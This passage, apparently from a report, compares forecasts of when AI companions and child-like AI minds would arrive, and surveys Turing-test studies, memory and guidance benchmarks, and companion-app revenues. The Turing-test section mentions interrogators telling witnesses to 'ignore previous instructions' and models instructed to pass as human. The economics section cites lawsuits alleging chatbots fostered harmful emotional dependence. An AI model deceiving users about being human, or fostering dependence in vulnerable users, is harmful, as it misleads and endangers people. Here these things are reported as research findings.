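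Putting a child-like mind and an adult one in order is easier for a specific job, where one can say which abilities are necessary and how good each has to be. Adults are better than four-year-olds at almost everything on these tests, so a machine can't reach the adult standard in every ability before it reaches the child's standard in every ability, even if it learns calculus before it can follow a line. The main exception is learning. If small children are better than adults at exploring, as Gopnik's work suggests, a machine could match an adult in every ability and still fall short of a child at exploring.

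Companions are harder to place in the order because they need different abilities. A companion that meets Wilks's five features has to converse, remember one person for years and get things done online, but it doesn't have to count blocks or solve mazes. Its weakest ability is memory, so its place depends on whether a searchable store of notes counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such stores as a "contortion" that hides a missing ability. If they are right to exclude them, both the companion and the child-like mind require machines that can store new memories of their own, and the rule can't be used to predict which will come first. A user, though, mostly cares whether the companion remembers her brother's name, and notes are enough for that. By her standard, the companion comes first, the child-like mind follows once machines can also see, learn and act as a small child does,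 and the complete adult mind comes last or together with the child-like one. Sloman's more demanding companion would first need most of the child's abilities.

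## Dated forecasts of the order and how they fared

Forecasters have given dates for talking companions, human-like conversation or child-like minds, and several of those dates have passed. A forecaster can be decades off on every date and still get the order right, so the order should be judged separately. Most of these forecasts use the Turing test or something like it, and few concern a companion in Wilks's sense.

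### Turing and Kurzweil

Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would make the correct identification at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, state this as a 30 per cent pass rate. Turing assumed that the computer would have about a billion binary digits of storage. Home computers had more than that by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could do what he expected. Language models reached his figure in five-minute experiments in the mid-2020s, about 25 years late.

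Turing gave no date for his child machine, which would have come before good conversation on one of his two routes. The machines that met his figure for the imitation game were not made by educating a child machine. This counts against the educational route more than against his forecast, which didn't depend on that route.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, wrote in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that he expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities around 2019 and machines to pass the Turing test in 2029. The first date was close but slightly late. XiaoIce and Replika were both running before 2019, and by then a great many people were talking to such personalities.

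The second date is harder to grade because it depends on which version of the test is used. Machines have already passed the five-minute version, but the bet Kurzweil made on his date in 2002 runs until 2029 and has much stricter rules. Each of three judges gets two hours with every candidate. The order he predicted was the safer part of his forecast. People had confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, so it was a fair guess that they would form relationships with machines that couldn't yet pass for human.

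### The 2009 conference survey

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, came closest to asking specialists about the order directly. One of them was Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI nursery. In March 2009 they questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. All but four were doing AI research, and six were PhD students. Each respondent gave dates for four milestones:

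- passing the Turing test;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight or nine;
- doing science worthy of a Nobel prize;
- going beyond the human level altogether.

The respondents gave several dates for each milestone, each for a different probability that machines would have reached it by then. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the median dates for a 50 per cent chance as 2030 for the third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The median for superhuman intelligence was also 2045, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The ranges were wide. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives the median date for passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance.

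The respondents disagreed about the order, although the medians put machines managing a child's schoolwork ten years before adult conversation. They were unanimous only that superhuman intelligence would not come before any of the other three. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary of the results, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) said that the disagreement had somewhat surprised them, and quoted reasons for several different orders.

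One respondent thought that a machine able to pass the third-grade exam might come first because better language processing could get a program through it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Two others expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test. They argued that a machine that passes for human needs the same kinds of intelligence as a scientist and must also hide its superiority, or fake irrationality and emotion. The survey paper also gives the more obvious argument for the opposite order, that people learn to hold a conversation long before they can do research.

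Another respondent later defended the science-first order in a blog post that borrowed the article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He had told the survey that human minds get bored, wander off and think about sex, none of which helps anyone win a Nobel prize. He saw no compelling reason to spend money on giving a machine such habits. He was also puzzled that 42 per cent of respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, while only 38 per cent expected one to have a third-grader's abilities in that time. He wondered whether ELIZA's fame had misled people about how easy the test was. But with 21 respondents, those percentages correspond to nine people and eight, so the difference may be only one person.

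His argument about human habits has aged badly. Those habits turned out to be easy to imitate, because a language model learns from what people have written, including how they express boredom and flirt. Many people also wanted machines with human foibles, as XiaoIce's designers knew when they gave it the character of an affectionate teenager.

The median order has held up so far. Language models can now pass exams far harder than a third-grader's, and they have passed the short Turing test, so the first two milestones came well before 2030 and 2040. People still disagree about whether any machine has done Nobel-quality science by itself. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence are probably more optimistic than most about its arrival. If so, even a relatively optimistic group overestimated how long conversation would take.

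The error may be smaller than it looks, though. Some respondents asked which version of the Turing test to consider, and were encouraged to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. A median of 2040 for the longer test could still be right or even too early.

The third-grade milestone was meant to stand for a child's intelligence, but passing the exam requires less than that. One respondent said so in 2009, and that undated prediction was the most useful in the survey.

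Most of the other respondents said that robotics was probably unnecessary for general intelligence. They also thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. Some questionnaires gave that sum as $1 billion because of a typing error, so the answers about money are hard to use.

Larger surveys don't settle the order either. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts, and 170 people replied. The survey asked about a single milestone, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom noted that such a machine could very likely pass the Turing test too. If so, a machine would pass the test no later than one reached adult-level ability, but the survey didn't ask when a machine would have child-like cognition.

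### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who helped to found the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made the most detailed set of predictions and has graded them in public. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published them on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. Many of the dates are of the form "no earlier than", and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Four of the predictions together form an order:

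| What Brooks predicted | Date he gave in 2018 | His verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
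| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks therefore put a talking machine that remembers its user at least 25 years ahead of one that understands people as a small child does. He expected the talking machine to spread quickly once built, because millions of homes already had a smart speaker from Google or Amazon. His list also includes a robot as attentive as a dog. Wilks had remarked that dogs make excellent companions while knowing nothing, but Brooks thinks such a robot is much harder to build than most people imagine.

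In January 2024, Brooks judged that half of his prediction of a conversational agent had come true. People could now speak to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it could not update any memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote, "I was too optimistic". He thought that an agent built on a language model would need some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself. He also suggested that his prediction might have come true if language models had never appeared, though the agent would have spoken less well.

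This is partly right. In 2010 the Senior Companion could remember its user's relatives but could discuss little besides photographs. The first ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, though it kept no memory of a conversation after it ended.

Brooks is arguably too hard on himself here. In 2018 he predicted only an agent that "carries long term context", and by 2025 companion apps and general assistants were keeping notes about their users from one conversation to the next. In 2026 he applied a stricter standard, a coherent agent that talks as if it understands people's emotions and expectations. The prediction failed by that standard, but by its original wording it was roughly on time if retrieved notes count as context.

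The three later entries have not really been tested. Brooks's prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2048 can be proved wrong before then only if somebody builds it early, so it looks better with each year that nobody does. Nobody has yet built a faithful robot dog that would prove him wrong.

Brooks's robot predictions have mostly been too hopeful. In 2018 he predicted that two kinds of robot would arrive no earlier than 2028: one that can help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that can carry a parcel from a van to just inside the front door. By July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he was confident that neither would be in use by 2028. He also described his dates for a robot that finds its way around an ordinary home, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, as "in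 real danger", because nobody had demonstrated one even in a laboratory.

Brooks observes that a child of three or four can wander through a cluttered house on a first visit, and by four can open doors with unfamiliar handles. This is the kind of competence Sloman describes, and Brooks has been moving his estimate of when machines will have it later. He marks himself down on these points, although he grades his own forecasts and has a stake in robotics as a founder of robot companies.

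### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and the site combines their answers. It has two long-running questions on general AI, both opened in 2020. The easier one asks about the first "weakly general" system. Its conditions appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question. A single system must:

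1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner prize, a contest in typed conversation;
2. get at least 90 per cent on sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen and the demonstrators;
3. do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
4. learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than a hundred hours of play.

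The system must also be integrated, able, for example, to explain its answer to a maths problem or report on its progress in the game. None of the tasks is physical, though the game comes closest. Because hours of play are limited, the game also tests sample efficiency, a strength of small children. The mathematics condition limits training less strictly. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but it can also include other maths problems.

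Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is the harder question. It requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to catch the machine out and both sides can also send pictures and sound. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hands.

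Anything that met the harder conditions would meet most of the easier ones, so the order of the two dates is largely built into the questions, and the length of the gap is more informative. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the medians were 2028 for the weakly general system and 2040 for the general one. The latest medians, from around the middle of 2026, are 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The gap shrank from about twelve years to about three, almost entirely because the date for the general system moved closer.

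These medians are not very stable. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of April 2028 in early 2026, and other medians recorded that year for the harder question are almost two years later than November 2030. The forecasters also disagree. The middle half of their answers runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the easier question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one.

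The easier question remained open after one of its own median forecast dates had passed. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the betting question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold. One trader bet against it because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system, not because of conversation. The question also requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, so a system could be capable of everything on the list before anyone shows that it is.

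Neither question closely matches a companion system or a child-like mind. A two-hour conversation can't show whether a machine will remember its user's brother next year, and most four-year-olds couldn't assemble the model car. Forecasters expect convincing typed conversation to arrive before a system that combines conversation with manual skill, but the expected gap has been shrinking.

### Which errors recur

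The table puts the forecasts side by side. For the survey it gives the medians, which many of the respondents would have disputed.

| Forecaster | Implied order | Dates | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | An educated child machine, then human-like conversation (one of two routes) | Conversation by about 2000 | Conversation about 25 years late, without the child machine |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Relationships with automated personalities, then the Turing test | 2019 and 2029 | Relationships slightly early; short test passed early, long test open |
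| Baum and colleagues, survey of 2009 | Third-grade exam, Turing test, Nobel-quality science | 2030, 2040 and 2045 | Exam and short test early; science in dispute |
| Brooks, 2018 | Conversational agent with memory, mouse, dog, six-year-old | 2025, then no earlier than 2030, 2048 and 2050 | Agent late by his own grading, on time by a looser one; the rest open |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Typed conversation with other mental tests, then harder conversation with physical skill | September 2027 and November 2030 | Both open; an earlier median for the first passed in October 2025 |

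The dates are wrong in both directions. Turing's date was far too early, and the 2009 respondents' dates were too late. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike most often place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that the experts' predictions look just like earlier ones that failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored recent predictions against the previous eighteen months and found nearly all of them too slow, which counts against the standing bias towards optimism that the earlier failures might suggest. Brooks's list suggests that the direction of the error depends partly on the subject, since the robots he hoped for are behind even his cautious dates.

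A different and more consistent mistake among forecasters is to choose a test that a person would need a whole set of abilities to pass, but that a machine then passes with fewer. Passing the third-grade exam, for example, was supposed to indicate a third-grader's mind. People who converse easily can also remember last week, but Brooks's 2024 grading describes a machine that conversed easily without that memory. Forecasts that assume such abilities come together can be roughly right about when a machine will pass the test and still be wrong about what kind of machine it will be.

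Five sets of forecasts is a small sample, and the sets aren't independent, because the later forecasters knew the earlier forecasts and how they had turned out. The grades also involve judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades a survey of 32 AI milestones, says it is hard to tell exactly when a machine first reached a milestone.

The more serious gap is that no forecast about the child-like mind has come due. The milestones whose dates have passed concern conversation and exams, and Brooks does not expect a machine comparable to a six-year-old before 2050. Sloman, who had the best argument for putting the child's understanding first, never set a date for either machine, so his order can't be checked as a dated forecast.

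## Does good conversation require general understanding?

Sloman's order rests on the claim that a helpful companion needs much of a small child's understanding of the world. Researchers can now test this claim, and the answer depends on what the conversation has to achieve. Language models have performed very differently on tests of three abilities: passing for human for five minutes, keeping track of somebody's life for months, and telling that person how to get a stuck slice of bread out of a toaster.

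### Passing as human for a few minutes

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first circulated in March 2025, reports on a version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen. Both witnesses try to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator has to say which one is the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, which gave 1,023 usable games with a median of eight messages.

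The second witness matters because, in simpler tests with only one, a trusting interrogator can call every witness human. With two, an interrogator who is only guessing will pick the machine half the time, so a machine picked 50 per cent of the time is indistinguishable from a person in this setting. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

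Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included useful facts, such as recent news. In the longer one, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked this persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human.

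| Machine | Persona | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test does not measure understanding. GPT-4.5 was judged human twice as often when its instructions gave it a persona, although the persona added nothing to its knowledge of the world. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA, even though it can explain a tax form and ELIZA cannot.

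The interrogators mostly didn't test for understanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the training text contains so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", in the UC San Diego article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

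But ELIZA's score also counts against the idea that tricks are enough. Yudkowsky's 1999 design relied on users being as easy to please as ELIZA's had been. When compared side by side with a real person, ELIZA lost about three games in four. The models with personas had something ELIZA lacked, though the test can't show whether it was understanding or much greater skill at imitating how people write.

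### Longer tests, other languages and speech

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa had been chosen in 65 per cent of the five-minute games with online workers, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but they still chose LLaMa more than half the time. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real group discussions from machine-written ones, found that length made no significant difference overall. Fifteen minutes is still only an eighth of the two hours that Kurzweil's bet allows each judge.

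The result has held in at least one other language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the test in Finnish, in Finland, but notes that other versions of the test have had different results. Speech is harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged recorded dialogues. They were right 73 per cent of the time overall, and 84 per cent of the time when the dialogue was between a human and a machine. A companion for somebody who can't manage small buttons would have to talk aloud, and on this evidence it would still sound like a machine. That would not conflict with Wilks's aims, since he never meant his Companions to pass for human.

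Critics have objected that such tests are too short. An online game called "Human or Not?" gave more than 1.5 million players two minutes with a stranger or a bot. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and 60 per cent of games against a bot. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the game's constraints hid weaknesses that free conversation would have exposed. The fifteen-minute test answers part of this objection, but its interrogators were ordinary people with no particular skill at catching machines.

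*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the usual complaints about the Turing test, including that it rewards deception and makes a poor benchmark, largely come from Weizenbaum's reinterpretation and are unfair to Turing. That may be right about Turing, who wanted the interrogator to be able to ask about almost any human activity. An interrogator who did so thoroughly would be testing for general understanding, but the interrogators in these experiments mostly asked people how their day was going.

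### Remembering one person for months

None of these games requires a machine to remember anything from last week. LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is the most widely used test that does. It has 500 questions, each about a long record of conversations between a user and an assistant. *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the record for each question has more than 50 sessions and 500 turns. Some questions can't be answered from the record, and the correct response to those is to decline to answer.

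*MemReader* (2026) uses LongMemEval to compare several memory systems that developers can add to a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| What the question asks for | MIRIX | Zep | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 73 | 93 | 83 | 93 |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 64 | 75 | 27 | 23 |
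| A reply that suits the user's preferences | 53 | 53 | 90 | 80 |
| Facts from several sessions put together | 30 | 47 | 63 | 67 |
| The current version of a fact that has changed | 53 | 74 | 67 | 90 |
| When something happened, or in what order | 26 | 54 | 72 | 76 |
| All questions | 43 | 64 | 66 | 72 |

*MemReader*'s larger system matched the highest overall score and did best on questions about changed facts and about time. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) says these are the two kinds of question that separate good memory systems from weak ones.

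A system might get a fact wrong after it changes. Suppose Ruth mentions in March that her brother Daniel lives in Bristol, and in August that he has moved to Leeds. If the software searches for notes similar in meaning to her latest remark, it finds both, because both are about where Daniel lives, but similarity doesn't show which one is still true. Dates on the notes would solve this case. They wouldn't be enough if Ruth never said that Daniel had moved and only complained about how long the train from Leeds had taken him. The system would then have to infer from her complaint that the note about Bristol is out of date.

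More oddly, Mem0 and Memobase wrongly answered about three-quarters of the questions about what the assistant had said, probably because they save facts about the user and discard most of the rest. A companion with such a memory would store the name of Ruth's doctor but not its promise to remind her about the appointment.

LongMemEval is also easier than real life in some ways. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that the test presents the whole history in a single input, so the system doesn't have to retain anything across a restart. *MemOps* (2026) criticises such tests for checking only the final answer, which may be right even if the system never updated its memory store properly. LongMemEval also prompts recall with a question, whereas a companion has to remember without being asked whether a user's sister is still alive before suggesting that the user call her.

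Forgetting seems to make a companion worse company, if Grudin was right about why Zo's heaviest users gave up. But a good memory isn't enough, since a companion could remember everything about Ruth and still bore her.

These results don't suggest that a companion needs a child's grasp of the physical world to remember its user. Much of the work is keeping records, and the wide spread between the four systems suggests that how developers organise those records matters a good deal. Noticing what a remark about a train implies does take common sense, but about people's lives, which is the subject people write about most.

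### Helping with things in the room

Sloman's demand is different because the companion must give advice about objects in front of the user. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) selected 115 recorded sessions from two collections. In each session, a person did a practical task, such as making coffee, while a human instructor watched through a camera on the person's head and gave spoken guidance. The researchers identified what prompted each of the instructor's remarks and counted a remark as necessary if the person would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information.

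They also marked when each necessary remark would have been useful. Suppose someone baking a cake reaches for the salt instead of the sugar. There are signs of trouble at second 10, the mistake is clear at second 14, and the salt is in the bowl by second 20. A system that gives the right warning at second 14 scores 1. A warning before then loses up to 0.7 of a point, in proportion to the square of how early it is, so a warning at second 12 scores about 0.83. After second 14 the score falls slowly at first and then quickly, to 0.84 at second 17 and 0.51 at second 19. A warning that is wrong or comes after second 20 scores 0. The system's score is its average over all necessary remarks.

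Zhao and colleagues tested five systems, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live and their own agent. Each received a description of the task and its steps, along with the real conversation up to that point. On unprompted remarks, such as warnings, no system scored above 0.07. The human instructors scored 0.92 on one collection and 0.88 on the other.

That comparison favors the human instructors because their own remarks set the standard. What they said was right by definition, so their score measures only how close they came to the ideal moment. A different instructor would sometimes say something just as good and get no credit. Still, nobody would expect a second competent instructor to score as low as 0.07.

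Zhao and colleagues then gave two of the systems more and more help on one of the collections, to find out where the trouble lay. These are Gemini's scores for unprompted remarks:

| Help that Gemini received | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the task description and the conversation | 0.06 |
| A signal at each moment when a remark was necessary | 0.26 |
| The kind of event as well, such as an error | 0.27 |
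| The specific facts as well, such as what the person had just done | 0.35 |

Gemini improved most when it was told when to speak. Much of its weakness was therefore in recognizing that something needed to be said. It isn't clear why it still scored only 0.35 when it was given both the timing and the facts. Some of its remarks were presumably wrong, but others may have been sensible advice that differed from the instructor's, or may have come too late.

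A system can also score higher by talking more. When the researchers let a language model decide directly whether to speak, instead of using their agent's more careful procedure, its score for unprompted remarks rose from 0.05 to 0.12 on the same collection. But it also made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute and talked over the user for three-quarters of the time the user was speaking, which would be too disruptive for someone cooking. The human instructors spoke much less. In the collection where people had read the recipe beforehand, the instructors said nothing after 70 per cent of completed steps.

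*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using a larger set of 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness and household tasks. At each test moment, the model receives the last minute of video and the conversation so far, and either speaks or answers "Silent". Models including Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL were reasonably good at telling people what to do next, but much worse at detecting mistakes and explaining how to correct them.

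The two studies aren't independent, since about two-thirds of the *GuideMe* videos come from a collection that Zhao and colleagues also used. A language model wrote the reference conversations in *GuideMe*, so they may differ from what a human coach would say. But the pattern fits Sloman's ladder sequence well, because an unprompted warning about a loose rung is the kind of remark these systems are worst at.

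### The stuck toast

A companion can converse well and still fail to help. In an invented example, Harold, who is 84, tells the camera-equipped companion on his kitchen shelf that a slice of bread is stuck in the toaster. It sympathises, then tells him to unplug the toaster, let it cool, turn it upside down and shake it gently, and not to put anything metal inside. This is sound advice, and a language model could have learned it from safety leaflets. It wouldn't give the companion away in a Turing test either, if the wording were a little less tidy.

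The companion adds that Harold can slide out the crumb tray at the back, as he did in the spring. Harold can't find one there, because his daughter bought him a new toaster in August. The companion has notes about both toasters but used the ones about the old toaster. This is a failure of memory, and so far it has only wasted a minute of Harold's time and annoyed him.

Then he says, "Right, that's out." He has unplugged the kettle, whose flex lies across the toaster's. If the companion replies, "Well done, now turn it over," someone reading only the transcript would see nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the companion has to follow a flex from the socket to the appliance, a task close to the tangled-line puzzles on which vision models did badly in *BabyVision*. It also has to speak up without being asked, before Harold loses patience and puts a fork in the toaster, which is still plugged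 in.

A companion that knew how easily people pull out the wrong plug could ask Harold to run a finger along the flex from the toaster to find where it ends, as a sensible friend on the telephone would. So poor vision doesn't have to lead to bad advice, provided the companion understands enough about kitchens to know what it can't see and why that matters.

### Two ways to read the results

One reading is that good conversation does not require general understanding. On this view, a language model has learned how people talk, and its advice is good when its training text contains advice on the same problem. The Turing-test results support this, because changing GPT-4.5's persona improved its results more than all its additional knowledge over ELIZA did. Replika's users also preferred a small model's replies to those of the far more capable GPT-3, which fits this view.

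The other reading is that models have acquired much of a general understanding from text and mainly lack a reliable way to connect it to the situation at hand. Gemini's score improved when it received the relevant facts, and current models give sensible warnings about wobbly chairs. Both findings support this reading. If Sloman was right that knowledge of materials doesn't depend on having a body, it isn't absurd to think a machine could learn some of it from descriptions.

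Some of the disagreement is only about the word "understanding". Someone who thinks language is AI-complete can always answer that a model that misses Harold's mistake didn't really understand the word "plug". The disagreement can be settled only where the two readings lead to different predictions, as they do for problems that nobody has written about.

Researchers could invent a kitchen appliance, describe its levers, springs and catches in a page of plain English, and ask a model what Harold should do when it jams. They could then change one detail, so that a spring pushes the tray out instead of pulling it in. This would reverse the right answer while leaving the page almost unchanged, much as a small change in wording changes the right answer in Winograd's councilmen example. Finally, they could show the model the jammed appliance through a camera instead of describing the jam.

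| Problem | If talk is separable from understanding | If models have learned to understand from text |
|---|---|---|
| A common appliance, described in words | Good advice | Good advice |
| The invented appliance, described in words | Fluent advice that often misses the changed spring | Good advice, which changes when the spring does |
| The invented appliance, seen through a camera | Fluent but often wrong | Often wrong, but good once someone describes what the camera shows |

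The most important version of the test is the one that describes the invented appliance in words. If a model failed only the camera version, that would show that it sees badly, which both sides already accept. The experiment would also need people who had never seen the appliance, including some five-year-olds with an adult to read the page to them, and judges who accept any advice that works.

The help Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini goes some way in this direction, but their tasks were familiar and the systems had a list of the steps. For now, the results lean towards the second reading for practical advice in words and favour the first for small talk, where a machine can seem human without using most of what it knows. Sloman was right that an adviser without a body still has to see what its user is doing, but he seems to have been wrong to expect the knowledge behind the advice to be just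 as hard to get.

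## Where the money goes and what each kind of system costs

Someone has to pay for the computers and engineers that train a language model long before anyone can use it, and usually wants to earn that money back. What customers will pay for therefore strongly influences which kind of machine companies build first, even when engineers could build either.

### The commercial case for starting with companions

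A company that wants income quickly has good reasons to start with a companion. Wilks had picked out lonely old people as buyers, and Replika's mostly younger users showed that demand was wider. A companion also runs on a phone that its user already owns. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for premium features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The robot maker 1X asked $20,000 for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, when it began taking orders in 2025.

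A companion's mistakes also usually do less harm than a robot's. A user can correct a companion that misunderstands a remark, but a robot that misjudges a full teapot may scald somebody. A company can therefore sell an imperfect companion and improve it while customers are paying for it.

This argument works for teapots but not for users in serious distress. Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companion features as China tightens rules* mentions a wave of lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI alleging that chatbots fostered dangerous emotional dependence and, in extreme cases, led vulnerable people to suicide. A million wrong replies may do no harm before one leads to a death, and a company can't easily tell in advance which conversation will be dangerous.

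### The commercial case for starting with a general model

General systems could earn much more per customer. An employer who spends $60,000 a year on an employee might pay up to $6,000 a year for software that does a tenth of the job, which is fifty times the price of a year's subscription to Character.AI. Competition between suppliers would push the price well below that. Even so, a company with a model that could do office work would have little reason to sell it only as a companion.

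A general model also spreads its cost over many uses. One companion user costs roughly F/N + A/n + c a year, where F is the yearly cost of training and improving the model, N is the number of people who use it for any purpose, A is the yearly cost of turning it into a companion, n is the number of companion users, and c is the yearly cost of computing one user's replies.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $500 million, A is $10 million, n is 5 million and c is $4. One company trains a model only for its companion. Another is a general laboratory whose model has 200 million users, 5 million of whom use it as a companion. A third rents a model and pays $7 per user instead of $4, because the supplier wants to recover some of its training costs.

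| Company (invented figures) | Training, per user | Companion features, per user | Computing or rent, per user | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for its companion alone | $100 | $2 | $4 | $106 |
| General laboratory | $2.50 | $2 | $4 | $8.50 |
| Rents a model | Included in the rent | $2 | $7 | $9 |

The company that trains its own model would need 102 million users to get its cost down to the renter's $9. The general laboratory's cost is only 50 cents lower than the renter's. On these figures, it makes more financial sense to build a general model before a companion, but it doesn't much matter whether the laboratory or somebody else sells the companion.

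The result depends heavily on F, and Replika's success with a small model suggests that F needn't be so high. A company that needed to spend only $20 million a year on training would have a total cost of $10 per user, close to the other two. Cheap companions could then compete if their users wanted sympathy more than sound practical advice.

### What companion apps earn

Companion apps have many users and little income. People had downloaded them 220 million times by July 2025, and the apps brought in $82 million in the first half of that year, according to Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). Appfigures expected more than $120 million for the whole year, which looks cautious, since the same pace would have produced $164 million.

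Thubron reports in *Global app spending overtakes mobile games for the first time* that ChatGPT alone took $3.4 billion through app stores in 2025. That is 20 to 30 times as much as all companion apps together, depending on which total is used for them. The ChatGPT and companion app figures come from different companies, and both leave out payments on the web. The ChatGPT figure also leaves out sales to businesses. These omissions probably make the difference look smaller than it was.

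Some of ChatGPT's income comes from people who want company. If the $3.4 billion were divided in proportion to messages, the 1.9 per cent about relationships and personal reflection would account for about $65 million, roughly half of what the companion apps made. This is only a rough guide, because subscribers don't pay by the message, but it suggests that a minor use of a general product can earn substantial revenue by the standards of companion companies.

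Spending on general assistants has kept growing. In June, Sensor Tower (2026) expected people to spend more than $4 billion through AI apps in the first half of 2026, 36 per cent more than in the previous six months. It attributed the growth to subscriptions that people buy because they are useful. ChatGPT's mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May.

Companion apps may earn little per user. Character.AI, for example, had 20 million monthly users in early 2025 and was earning about $30 million a year by mid-year, or about $1.50 per user annually. If all of it had come from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, only about one user in 80 would have been paying. PYMNTS reports that the company hoped to reach $50 million a year by December, but that the cost of running large models for its users was still rising.

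### MiniMax's two businesses

The Chinese company MiniMax sells both kinds of product, which makes the comparison easier. It offers Talkie, a companion app known in China as Xingye, and a video generator called Hailuo AI. It also sells developers and other businesses access to its models. In its listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, MiniMax says the same set of models powers all of these, much as in the invented laboratory.

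MiniMax's consumer products earned most of its revenue at first. MiniMax (2026) reports that they brought in $21.2 million in the first half of 2025, about 70 per cent of the total. A year later, consumer revenue had doubled to $42.6 million, but sales to businesses and developers had grown eightfold, from $9.2 million to $73.9 million, and made up 63 per cent of the total. The consumer figures include the video generator, so they don't show how much Talkie earned.

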